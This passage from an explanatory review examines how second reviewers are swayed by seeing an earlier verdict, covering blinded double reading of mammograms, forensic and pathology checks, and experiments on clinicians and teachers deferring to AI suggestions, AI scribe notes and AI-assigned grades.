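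Seeing the first reader's opinion did not noticeably improve the results. It should have if the non-blinded readers were right to be influenced by it, as they may have been, since a trained colleague's recall is evidence of cancer. The programme detected 82.4% of cancers with blinded reading and 82.6% without, counting cancers that appeared within three years. With blinded reading, it recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96% against 4.16%), and a larger share of those recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). It detected cancer in 0.88% of women with blinded reading and 0.86% with non-blinded reading, a difference that could be chance.

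Second readers recalled 0.45 percentage points fewer women when blinded, but first readers of the same screens also recalled 0.26 points fewer. First readers have no earlier opinion to copy, so more than half of the gap may come from something other than copying, such as more experienced staff at the centres that chose blinding. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers may recall more women when they know a colleague will see their decision, or that regular blinded reading trains people to read better.

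Two further checks make it less likely that the whole difference comes from the choice of centres. When Cooper and colleagues adjusted for differences between centres and between readers, the odds of recall were still 13% lower with blinding for a woman of average age who had been screened before. At the six mixed centres, which had screened 179,573 of the women, the odds were 12% lower. These centres were not running an experiment either, and nobody knows why their readers turned blinding on for some women and off for others.

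### Why blinding raised recall in one country and lowered it in the other

The table shows the two studies, with the figure for blinded reading first in each pair. The d′ values are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

| | Southern Netherlands, Klompenhouwer and colleagues | England, Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How reading mode varied | By month | Mostly by centre |
| What happened after a disagreement | Recall | Arbitration |
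| Women recalled | 3.3% v 2.8% | 3.96% v 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 v 6.5 (could be chance) | 8.8 v 8.6 (could be chance) |
| Hit rate | 83% v 76% | 82.4% v 82.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.6% v 2.2% | 3.1% v 3.3% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22% v 23% | 22.1% v 20.6% |
| d′ | 2.9 v 2.7 | 2.8 v 2.8 |

Blinding produces more disagreements, and the two programmes handled them in opposite ways. Suppose the first reader recalls 100 women in England. A non-blinded second reader agrees on about 75 of them, leaving 25 for arbitration, while a blinded second reader agrees on about 70, leaving 30. Cooper and colleagues' counts imply that arbiters recalled only about one in five disputed women, if every agreed recall went ahead. The programme would therefore recall 75 + 5 = 80 women with non-blinded reading and 70 + 6 = 76 with blinded reading. Non-blinded reading leads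 to more recalls because, when the second reader copies a recall, the woman skips arbitration, which would probably have decided against recalling her.

Under the Dutch rule, all 100 women go to hospital whatever the second reader thinks. The second reader can change the outcome only for women whom the first reader cleared, and only by recalling them. Blinding can therefore raise the number of recalls through the second reader but can't lower it.

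The same Dutch team tested the effect of the rule for disagreements by asking a third radiologist to settle them retrospectively. Cooper and colleagues report that, with this arbitration added, the recall rate was 2.2% for blinded reading and 2.3% for non-blinded reading, so blinding no longer raised recalls. Of the women recalled, 31.2% had cancer with blinding and 27.5% without, a difference in the same direction as the English one. This is good evidence that the rule explains much of the contrast between the countries, because the original readings were the same and only the rule had changed. However, the third radiologist knew that no patient's care depended on the answer and might have been more cautious in a real clinic.

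Arbitration also lowered the hit rate, to 76% for blinded reading and 72.7% for non-blinded reading. Blinded reading with arbitration caught about the same share of cancers as non-blinded reading without it, and recalled 2.2% of women instead of 2.8%. An organisation that cares most about false alarms could therefore use blinded reading with arbitration to reduce them without missing more cancers. If it cares most about misses, it could recall every woman whom either blinded reader flags.

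The rule can't explain everything, though. English second readers treated women whom the first reader had cleared the same way with or without blinding, so under the Dutch rule, blinding them would have left the number of recalls about the same. Dutch readers evidently behaved differently. Disagreements accounted for 57% of recalls with blinded reading and only 29% without it, a far bigger change than in England. The total number of recalls also rose with blinding, so some of the new disagreements were probably over women whom the first reader had cleared and a non-blinded second reader would have cleared too.

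Dutch readers may have found it harder to contradict a "clear" they could see because no third person would check their decision. When only one reader in England recalls a woman, a colleague spends a few minutes checking the case, but in the Netherlands a single reader's recall sent her to hospital. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Dutch first readers may also have recalled more women in blinded months. If it is correct, the way an organisation settles disagreements affects how willing reviewers are to disagree.

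### Following the more experienced reader

Second readers may also care who gave the first opinion. In Scotland, those who choose to look at that opinion also see who gave it. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people, who formed 81 different pairs of first and second reader. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The average was 0.58, but pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

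Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more years of experience than they did. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's lead in experience was −0.40, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation between pairs. This pattern is hard to explain by skill alone. Four of the ten readers for whom de Vries and colleagues could make the comparison agreed with the same partners to a significantly different degree depending on whether they read first or second. The order wouldn't matter if agreement depended only on how similarly two people judge images.

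This may be sensible behaviour. A reader in their first year who sees that someone with 20 years' experience has cleared a mammogram has good reason to doubt their own suspicion. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified staff could start as non-blinded second readers, because they would learn from the first reader's opinions. Agreement also saves work, since a pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer women per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4.

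De Vries and colleagues found no sign that pairs who agreed more detected fewer cancers or recalled more women. But the data included 712 cancers, about nine per pair, so even a substantial loss would be hard to see. They also had no data on cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would include those that both readers had missed. And because the records don't show when a second reader looked at the first opinion, they could only infer the influence of experience from the pattern of agreement.

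Forensic firearms examiners similarly defer to rank. They compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and a second examiner then reviews the conclusion. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* describes one laboratory's casework, in which the two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of comparisons when the second was blinded to the first's conclusion and in 12.5% when the second was not. The odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher for higher-status examiners than for lower-status ones. According to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, the gap between blinded and non-blinded review was wider when the first examiner outranked the second.

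The difference in disagreement is many times larger than in English breast screening. One reason may be that the firearms examiners were grading the strength of evidence, which leaves more room for small differences than a choice between recalling a woman and clearing her. The study can't show which examiners were right, because in real cases nobody knows for certain which gun fired the bullet. Some of the extra disagreement under blinding may just be random variation in difficult judgements, which seeing the first opinion would have hidden. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* is more critical, and calls non-blinded verification worse than ineffective because this gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion separately. It describes an examiner who wrongly declared a match in a proficiency test and noted that a colleague had verified the conclusion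 "independently, but not blinded" and agreed without further discussion.

### Blinded checks of biopsies, fingerprints and medicines

The best experiment on whether seeing an earlier verdict changes expert judgement comes from skin pathology. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 specialists each diagnosed 18 skin biopsies on a five-step scale from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they diagnosed the same biopsies again. For a random subset of these, the researchers showed participants a real diagnosis by another specialist, chosen to be more or less severe than the participant's first diagnosis. For the rest, the researchers told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available.

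Each specialist judged the same slide twice, so the experiment controls for differences in skill and in how readily people diagnose cancer. Participants were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis when they had seen a more severe one, and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe diagnosis when they had seen a less severe one. Unlike the English mammogram readers, these specialists followed reassuring diagnoses as well as alarming ones. The effect was similar among those who had previously said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, which suggests that asking reviewers whether a diagnosis affects them is not much use.

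Some specialists abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, so seeing an earlier diagnosis can do harm. The study doesn't show that it does harm on average, because the researchers always chose an earlier diagnosis that contradicted the participant's own. In ordinary practice, many earlier diagnoses would agree with the second specialist's view or correct a mistake in it. Most of the specialists preferred to have the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion.

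Reading together can have much the same effect as seeing another reader's verdict. Geijer and Geijer summarise a 2001 Dutch experiment on finding lung cancer in 100 chest X-rays. Single readers caught 33% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 8% of the healthy images. When two people read separately and either could flag an image, they caught 46% and wrongly flagged 13%. When two people read side by side and agreed on an answer, they caught 37% and wrongly flagged 8%. But d′, which measures how well readers distinguish cancers from healthy images, is close to 1 in all three cases, so reading separately mostly made the pair more likely to flag images.

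Blinded second checks look especially promising for fingerprints, because different examiners seem to make different mistakes. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners comparing crime-scene prints with known people's prints missed 8.8% of true matches. When the same examiners saw the same prints months later, they avoided about 70% of their earlier misses. The paper estimates that a different examiner, working blinded, would disagree with 81% of the misses.

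By comparison, blinded second readers in the Dutch mammogram data caught only a third of the cancers that the first reader had missed. The misses in the fingerprint study were spread across different pairs of prints, so a second examiner rarely faced a pair that everybody got wrong. A few examiners also made a disproportionate share of the errors, and a colleague chosen at random was likely to be more accurate than they were. The 81% was calculated from separate examinations, not measured in a working verification scheme, so it doesn't show how many misses would remain if the second examiner could see the first one's conclusion.

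Many organisations wrongly think their checks are blinded. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a child's medicine before giving it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, of which the rules required a double-check for 3,563. In 92.5% of those cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be. Only 36 checks (1%) were free of such hints. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of this research, warns that when the first nurse shares such information, the second nurse's check tends to confirm what the first expects.

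Where the rules required a double-check, doses that had one were not significantly less likely to involve an error. Their odds of an error were 11% lower, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit remains possible. The study included only 36 blinded checks, too few to show that blinding would have done better.

Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful already. They may also have asked when a dose worried them, and hearing about that worry would give a colleague a reason to check carefully. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses checked.

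## Medical experiments with AI results

A doctor who sees "AI: suspicious" beside an X-ray learns the verdict and its source together. An experimenter can show or withhold the AI's verdict, or make it right or wrong, but testing the effect of the source label requires keeping the verdict the same and changing only its stated source. Few medical experiments do this. Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from experiments that made the verdict wrong. These show that doctors follow wrong verdicts, but not whether they would follow a colleague's wrong verdict any less.

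### The same result under two names

In Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), *AI adoption by human experts*, 372 Danish primary care doctors read descriptions of six patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again. For some doctors, chosen at random, the result came from a urine dipstick, a chemical test they use routinely. For the others, it came from an AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and 40% of those without one.

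The dipstick result changed the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The AI result changed them by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of this gap came from a minority who ignored the AI. About 34% of the doctors who saw AI results barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. The rest responded to a positive AI result about as strongly as to a positive dipstick.

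Even the doctors who used the AI tended to mishandle its negative results. A test with these error rates is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one, because a positive result doubles the odds of infection while a negative result divides them by three. A doctor who thinks an infection is 50% likely should therefore lower that estimate to 25% after a negative result. The estimates for all the doctors imply a drop to about 23% after a negative dipstick result but only to 35% after a negative AI result. Doctors were also 15 percentage points less likely to abandon a planned prescription when the negative result came from the AI rather than the dipstick. Huang and colleagues think this is because doctors are taught that the dipstick is good for ruling out infection but have no such rule for an AI tool with the same error rates.

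The dipstick was also the more familiar of the two, so some of the difference may be caution about anything new. Doctors also had some reason to discount the AI tool's result, because it drew on the patient's history, part of which they had already used in their first estimate. The patients were fictional, so the experiment measured how much weight doctors gave the result, not how many errors they made. But if the stated accuracy were true, doctors who ignored the result would make more mistakes on average.

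In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with written advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice and made it wrong for two of the X-rays. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI, and others read that the same advice came from an experienced radiologist.

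The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other doctors' ratings did not reliably differ. The label had no detectable effect on how often either group reached the right diagnosis, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got the diagnosis wrong every time. Each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. Still, the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did little to protect them from its errors, so what reviewers say about AI work is a poor guide to how well they check it.

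The label may have mattered more in Denmark because the doctors there had nothing to check the result against. A doctor can check written advice about an X-ray by looking at the X-ray again, but with a prediction calculated from thousands of patient records, the doctor can only decide how far to trust the tool.

Gaube and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the French mammogram experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, in which second readers corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person. But everyone in Gaube's experiment saw a source label, and the label "experienced radiologist" is informative too. The French readers had no label for some cases, and they also had a summary of the AI's common failures.

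### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating beside it, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

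These numbers compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so the gap includes both the help that radiologists got from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the results may not carry over to a real product in daily use.

Other experiments have tested the same doctors with and without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026, *Automation bias in action*) had 10 readers from the English screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*) had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, once unaided and three times with invented AI results that were wrong for 12 patients.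 *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* covers nine readers who looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. The table gives their results on the images that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | The AI's error | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancers | Hit rate | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarms | False-alarm rate | 79% | 61% |
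| Bernstein and colleagues, AI result kept on file | Missed cancers | Hit rate | 97% | 67% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, AI result kept on file | False alarms | False-alarm rate | 51% | 86% |
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced readers | False alarms | Scans rated other than unremarkable | 37% | 77% |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced readers | False alarms | Scans rated other than unremarkable | 37% | 37% |

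Readers in both cancer experiments missed far more cancers after the AI had missed them. In the English double-reading records, by contrast, a colleague's "clear" made almost no difference to the second reader. However, the experiments used sets of cases that were unusually difficult or that the AI got wrong unusually often, and an AI's "clear" may not have the same effect in a programme where nearly every woman is healthy.

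The second row is surprising because readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy women when the AI had marked something suspicious. The product scores each mark, and the scores could be low. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly recalled her without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the AI made readers more reluctant to recall both healthy women and women whose cancers it had missed, which looks at least partly like a change of criterion.

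Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the lower hit rate to this change, writing that the readers' visual search contracted. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points in the hit rate. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

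A simulation with trainee doctors supports this possibility. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees who had categorized a breast image correctly still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. Telling them to look harder would probably not have helped much, since they had already categorized the image correctly.

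Doctors may also follow an AI because disagreeing with it could look bad later. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by telling radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists repeated it 86.0% of the time if told the results would be kept and 80.5% if told they would be deleted. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists also missed it 33.0% of the time in the first case and 26.7% in the second. The difference in missed cancers could easily be chance. The difference in false alarms was statistically significant, but the analysis included only five radiologists and eight false alarms, so it amounts to about two readings out of 40.

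The idea still deserves a larger test. In an interview in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein discusses research suggesting that how jurors assign blame for a missed diagnosis depends on whether a radiologist using AI read the images once or twice. None of the Danish doctors mentioned liability when explaining how they had used the AI result, and malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark. Reviewers may treat the same label differently if they expect to be held responsible for a disagreement.

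Bernstein and colleagues also found that radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed (20.7% instead of 33.0%) when the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas on the images it did flag. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort, leaving more attention for the other images. Practice may also have contributed, because every radiologist did the session with boxes last. However, Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports on an experiment suggesting that doctors may rely too much on an AI that points out a specific area of an X-ray.

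Another approach is to hide the AI's verdict when it is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians working without AI correctly diagnosed 63% of the cases that the AI got wrong. Their accuracy on these cases fell to 53% when they saw the AI's output, but was 62% when the system withheld its less reliable predictions. Withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more diagnoses. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing, though the accuracy figures aren't enough to confirm this.

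### Two opinions from the same X-ray

A correct verdict helps only if the doctor combines it sensibly with other evidence. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate beside the image. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate still. Seeing the AI's estimate moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to it but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

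Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with AI when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with AI when they were unsure themselves, but worse when they had been confident that the patient was healthy.

To explain this, the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, describes how the radiologists combined the two opinions:

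log-odds of disease after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own.

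A radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still do at least as well as without it, because they would adjust their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI then estimates 30%. The AI has probably detected the same shadow and given it less weight than the radiologist did, so its estimate should probably lower the radiologist's. But a radiologist who treated the 30% as entirely new evidence would go up to 79%, because 30% is well above 10%. One who gave that evidence a weight of 0.26 would go up to 59%. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists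 raised their estimates on average, where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, had seen its output for 50 example patients, and had passed a comprehension test. Only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. The Danish doctors made a similar mistake despite an even more direct warning. Later in the experiment, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some read on every screen that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, while others read that it had not. Ideal reasoners would have changed their estimates by 7.3 percentage points less in the first group, but the two groups changed theirs by almost the same amount.

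So people can know where a verdict came from and still count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training corrects these mistakes, hospitals would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A hospital could also collect the two opinions separately and combine them with a formula, although radiologists might exaggerate if they knew a formula would adjust their answers.

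### A trial of a whole screening workflow

The harm from an AI's mistakes depends on how often it makes them. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms in Taib and colleagues' test, because they had chosen the images to include many errors. If an AI instead missed one cancer in 10, a reader whose hit rate dropped by 32 percentage points on those cancers would lose 3.2 points overall. That reader would still find more cancers overall if the AI raised their hit rate on the other cancers by 4 points.

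A large Swedish trial suggests that gains of this size are realistic. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) covers about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms did not increase, so discrimination improved. Cancers between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be chance. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

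This trial is the strongest evidence that AI can improve a medical review process, because it randomly assigned patients in real screening. But it provides almost no evidence about the effect of telling reviewers that AI was involved. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The two groups therefore differed in who read the images, how many people read them, and what those readers saw, as well as in whether they knew an AI was involved.

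The sorting itself could have changed how the radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their criterion when an AI has given them a set of cases with an unusually large share of cancers. This might happen even if they thought a colleague had sorted the cases.

To isolate the label's effect, the trial would have needed another group of women whose radiologists saw the same scores and marks without knowing that they came from an AI. The trial's result is consistent with the label helping, doing nothing, or doing some harm that the AI's help outweighed.

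Other research on AI-supported reading has the same limitation. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced an eye-tracking study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' detection of breast cancer closer to that of specialists. He thinks this study was so much more encouraging than Taib's because of who the readers were. The share of cases the AI got wrong could also explain much of the difference. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, which would at least keep their first judgement free of anchoring.

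### Checking drafts that an AI wrote

AI-written notes and messages are more like AI-written code than X-ray readings are. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. These doctors know that an AI wrote the draft, so if knowing this were enough to find errors, they should miss few.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted the errors in notes from three scribes already in use. About a quarter of the notes contained a verified error, excluding invented names and dates that access to the patient's record would have prevented. With those included, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard used. The study did not measure how many of these errors doctors let through.

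*Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes. All of them knew that AI had drafted their notes, but only 41% said they corrected nearly all of them, and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. Some of the doctors who rarely made corrections may have had better software or simpler consultations, and some may have ignored trivial mistakes. But if their scribes were similar to those that Fox and colleagues examined, some of these doctors probably signed notes with errors.

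Planted errors give a better measure of how well people check. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues put common errors into 200 radiology reports, such as missing or extra words, misspellings and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists found 89% of the errors, and less senior doctors found 80%. Physicians did much worse in a study of clinical notes that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses for comparison. When they reviewed notes without the source document, they found only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions.

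This gap is probably due to the kind of error. A radiologist can often notice that a report says "left" in one sentence and "right" in another. But a note that leaves out a patient's allergy may read well, and a doctor who has only the note has nothing to compare it with. Telling that doctor that an AI wrote the note might make them uneasy but wouldn't reveal what was missing, whereas a transcript of the consultation would. Neither set of figures includes a comparison between reviewers who knew that an AI was involved and reviewers who did not, so they can't show how much a label would add in either case.

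Without a label, clinicians don't recognise AI drafts very reliably. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals guessed whether AI or a doctor had written each of 20 replies to patients. They correctly identified 73% of the messages by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, but only 50% of those by doctors, which they often suspected were by AI. This gives a d′ (a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, where 0 is chance) of only about 0.6.

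Clinicians who know that a draft comes from an AI often change it. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world trials used few of the AI's draft replies to patients, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent. This is some evidence of scrutiny, but these studies often measured how much of the text changed, and a doctor might shorten a long-winded message but leave a wrong dose in it.

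It also matters whether AI drafts are worse than human ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists', and judged that 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively, had missed a finding. With rates this close, a reviewer who becomes much stricter on seeing "AI-drafted" will catch some extra errors, but has about as much reason to be stricter with a colleague's report.

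## Grades and translations attributed to a machine

Researchers have put source labels, some of them false, on both verdicts (marks on students' exercises) and pieces of work (translations), while keeping the mark or text the same. The evidence on grades comes from one large experiment with teachers. The translation experiments are much smaller, but they are closer to a reviewer's usual job of finding errors that nobody has pointed out.

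### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to regrade one exercise each in their own subject. The exercise had five parts, and a list beside it stated which were right and which were wrong, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given this mark, and the others read that an AI grading system had. The mark was too harsh in one version, where the student had four parts right and deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student had one part right and deserved 2.

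The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, in either direction, and called this distance the grading fairness gap. For the student who deserves 8, a teacher who gives 6 has a gap of 2, and one who leaves the mark at 5 has a gap of 3.

| The mark of 5 was | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Raw difference | Difference with controls (95% confidence interval) |
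|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.20 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure, a 22% wider gap, is the difference after controls (0.30) divided by the gap for a colleague's mark (1.38). Without controls, the difference is only about 14%. The controls include age, experience and how generously the teacher had marked an earlier exercise. Random assignment should already have made the groups similar in these respects, so it is slightly concerning that the controls raised the estimate by half. But the difference was already 0.26, and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), when the analysis controlled only for the teacher's subject and county.

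If every teacher had either left the 5 alone or corrected it to 8, a difference of 0.30 would mean that the AI label led one more teacher in ten to let the wrong mark stand. Nearly half would have let it stand even when it was attributed to a colleague. So the label modestly worsened a problem that was already large. Some of that larger problem is presumably anchoring on the 5, and some may come from teachers' own marking habits. The experiment can't separate the two because every teacher saw a mark.

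The label had a larger effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). The effect was small and could easily be chance among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an August 2026 article about the research, presents younger, more qualified and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper, however, notes that the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, including age, and advises caution about the differences between groups. The groups also probably share many members, since the younger teachers may be the ones with further degrees, so these may not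 be four separate findings.

### Harsh errors and lenient errors

The AI label had no detectable effect on lenient marks. Goulas and colleagues conclude that the direction of an AI's error determines whether people defer to it, and report that the difference between the two directions was significant when they analysed all the teachers together. The separate results are less convincing, because the confidence interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include +0.30, the effect found for harsh marks. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that teachers defer to a harsh AI, but only weak evidence that they don't defer to a lenient one.

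Teachers who saw a lenient AI mark ended up 1.81 points away from the fair grade on average, farther than those who saw a harsh one, although the paper also describes them as overriding the lenient marks and returning to the fair grade. Teachers corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones whether the marks came from the AI or a colleague, perhaps because few teachers like giving a student 2 out of 10. This reluctance makes it hard to compare the gap for harsh marks directly with the gap for lenient ones. It doesn't affect the comparison between the AI and the colleague, because both gave the same mark to the same work.

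If the asymmetry is real, it fits some of the medical evidence. A harsh mark is like a false alarm because it overstates the faults in a piece of work, and a lenient mark is like a miss because it understates them. English mammogram readers and the Danish doctors were also more willing to accept a report of a problem than a reassurance, though the skin pathologists followed both.

An AI label that makes reviewers keep the AI's false alarms, but not its misses, would be tolerable where a false alarm only wastes a few minutes. It is worse in grading, where each false alarm takes away marks a student earned. A school has at least some chance of finding these errors later, because a student whose grade is too low might appeal, while one whose grade is too high will probably not complain.

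### Did the teachers think the AI was more competent?

Goulas and colleagues explain the result by what teachers thought of the grader. After choosing a mark, each teacher rated the colleague or the AI on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, and attributed 0.22 of the 0.30 points to perceived ability and 0.14 to perceived responsibility. These add up to more than 0.30 because the analysis took each quality separately, and teachers who rated a grader highly on one tended to do so on the other. In the Monash article, Megalokonomou says that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

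The ratings don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions of the experiment. The gap was smaller when the mark was harsh, apparently because teachers rated a harsh colleague lower than a lenient one. They rated the AI about the same either way, so strictness doesn't seem to have made it look better.

The arithmetic is also odd. The part of an effect that runs through perceived ability is how much the AI label changes perceived ability multiplied by how much the gap changes with perceived ability. If the label lowers perceived ability, the first factor is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second is negative too. That would mean teachers who thought the grader was more able left smaller gaps, which is the opposite of deferring to competence. The controls might reverse the sign of the first factor, but an explanation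 that depends on this isn't very secure.

Even consistent ratings would be hard to interpret, because the teachers gave them after grading. This order sensibly kept the rating questions from influencing the marks, but a teacher who has just left a 5 unchanged has a reason to say that whoever gave it was competent. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is only suggestive, and propose experiments that would vary the grader's track record directly.

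Another possible explanation is that teachers may have assumed the AI was following a marking scheme in which some parts counted for more than others. A colleague who gives 5 for four right answers out of five has probably made a slip, but a computer rarely miscounts. Teachers could therefore defer to the AI's mark without thinking it a better judge of students' work. If so, they should also defer to lenient AI marks. The experiment didn't detect this, but can't rule it out.

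The teachers' general dislike of AI grading did little to protect them from its errors. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0. Three-quarters of the written comments that expressed reservations raised ethical concerns, such as whether an AI would take account of a student's illness or learning difficulties. A teacher with that worry should be especially quick to raise a harsh AI mark. Similarly, the radiologists who rated AI advice as worse still followed it.

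### An error that nobody had to look for

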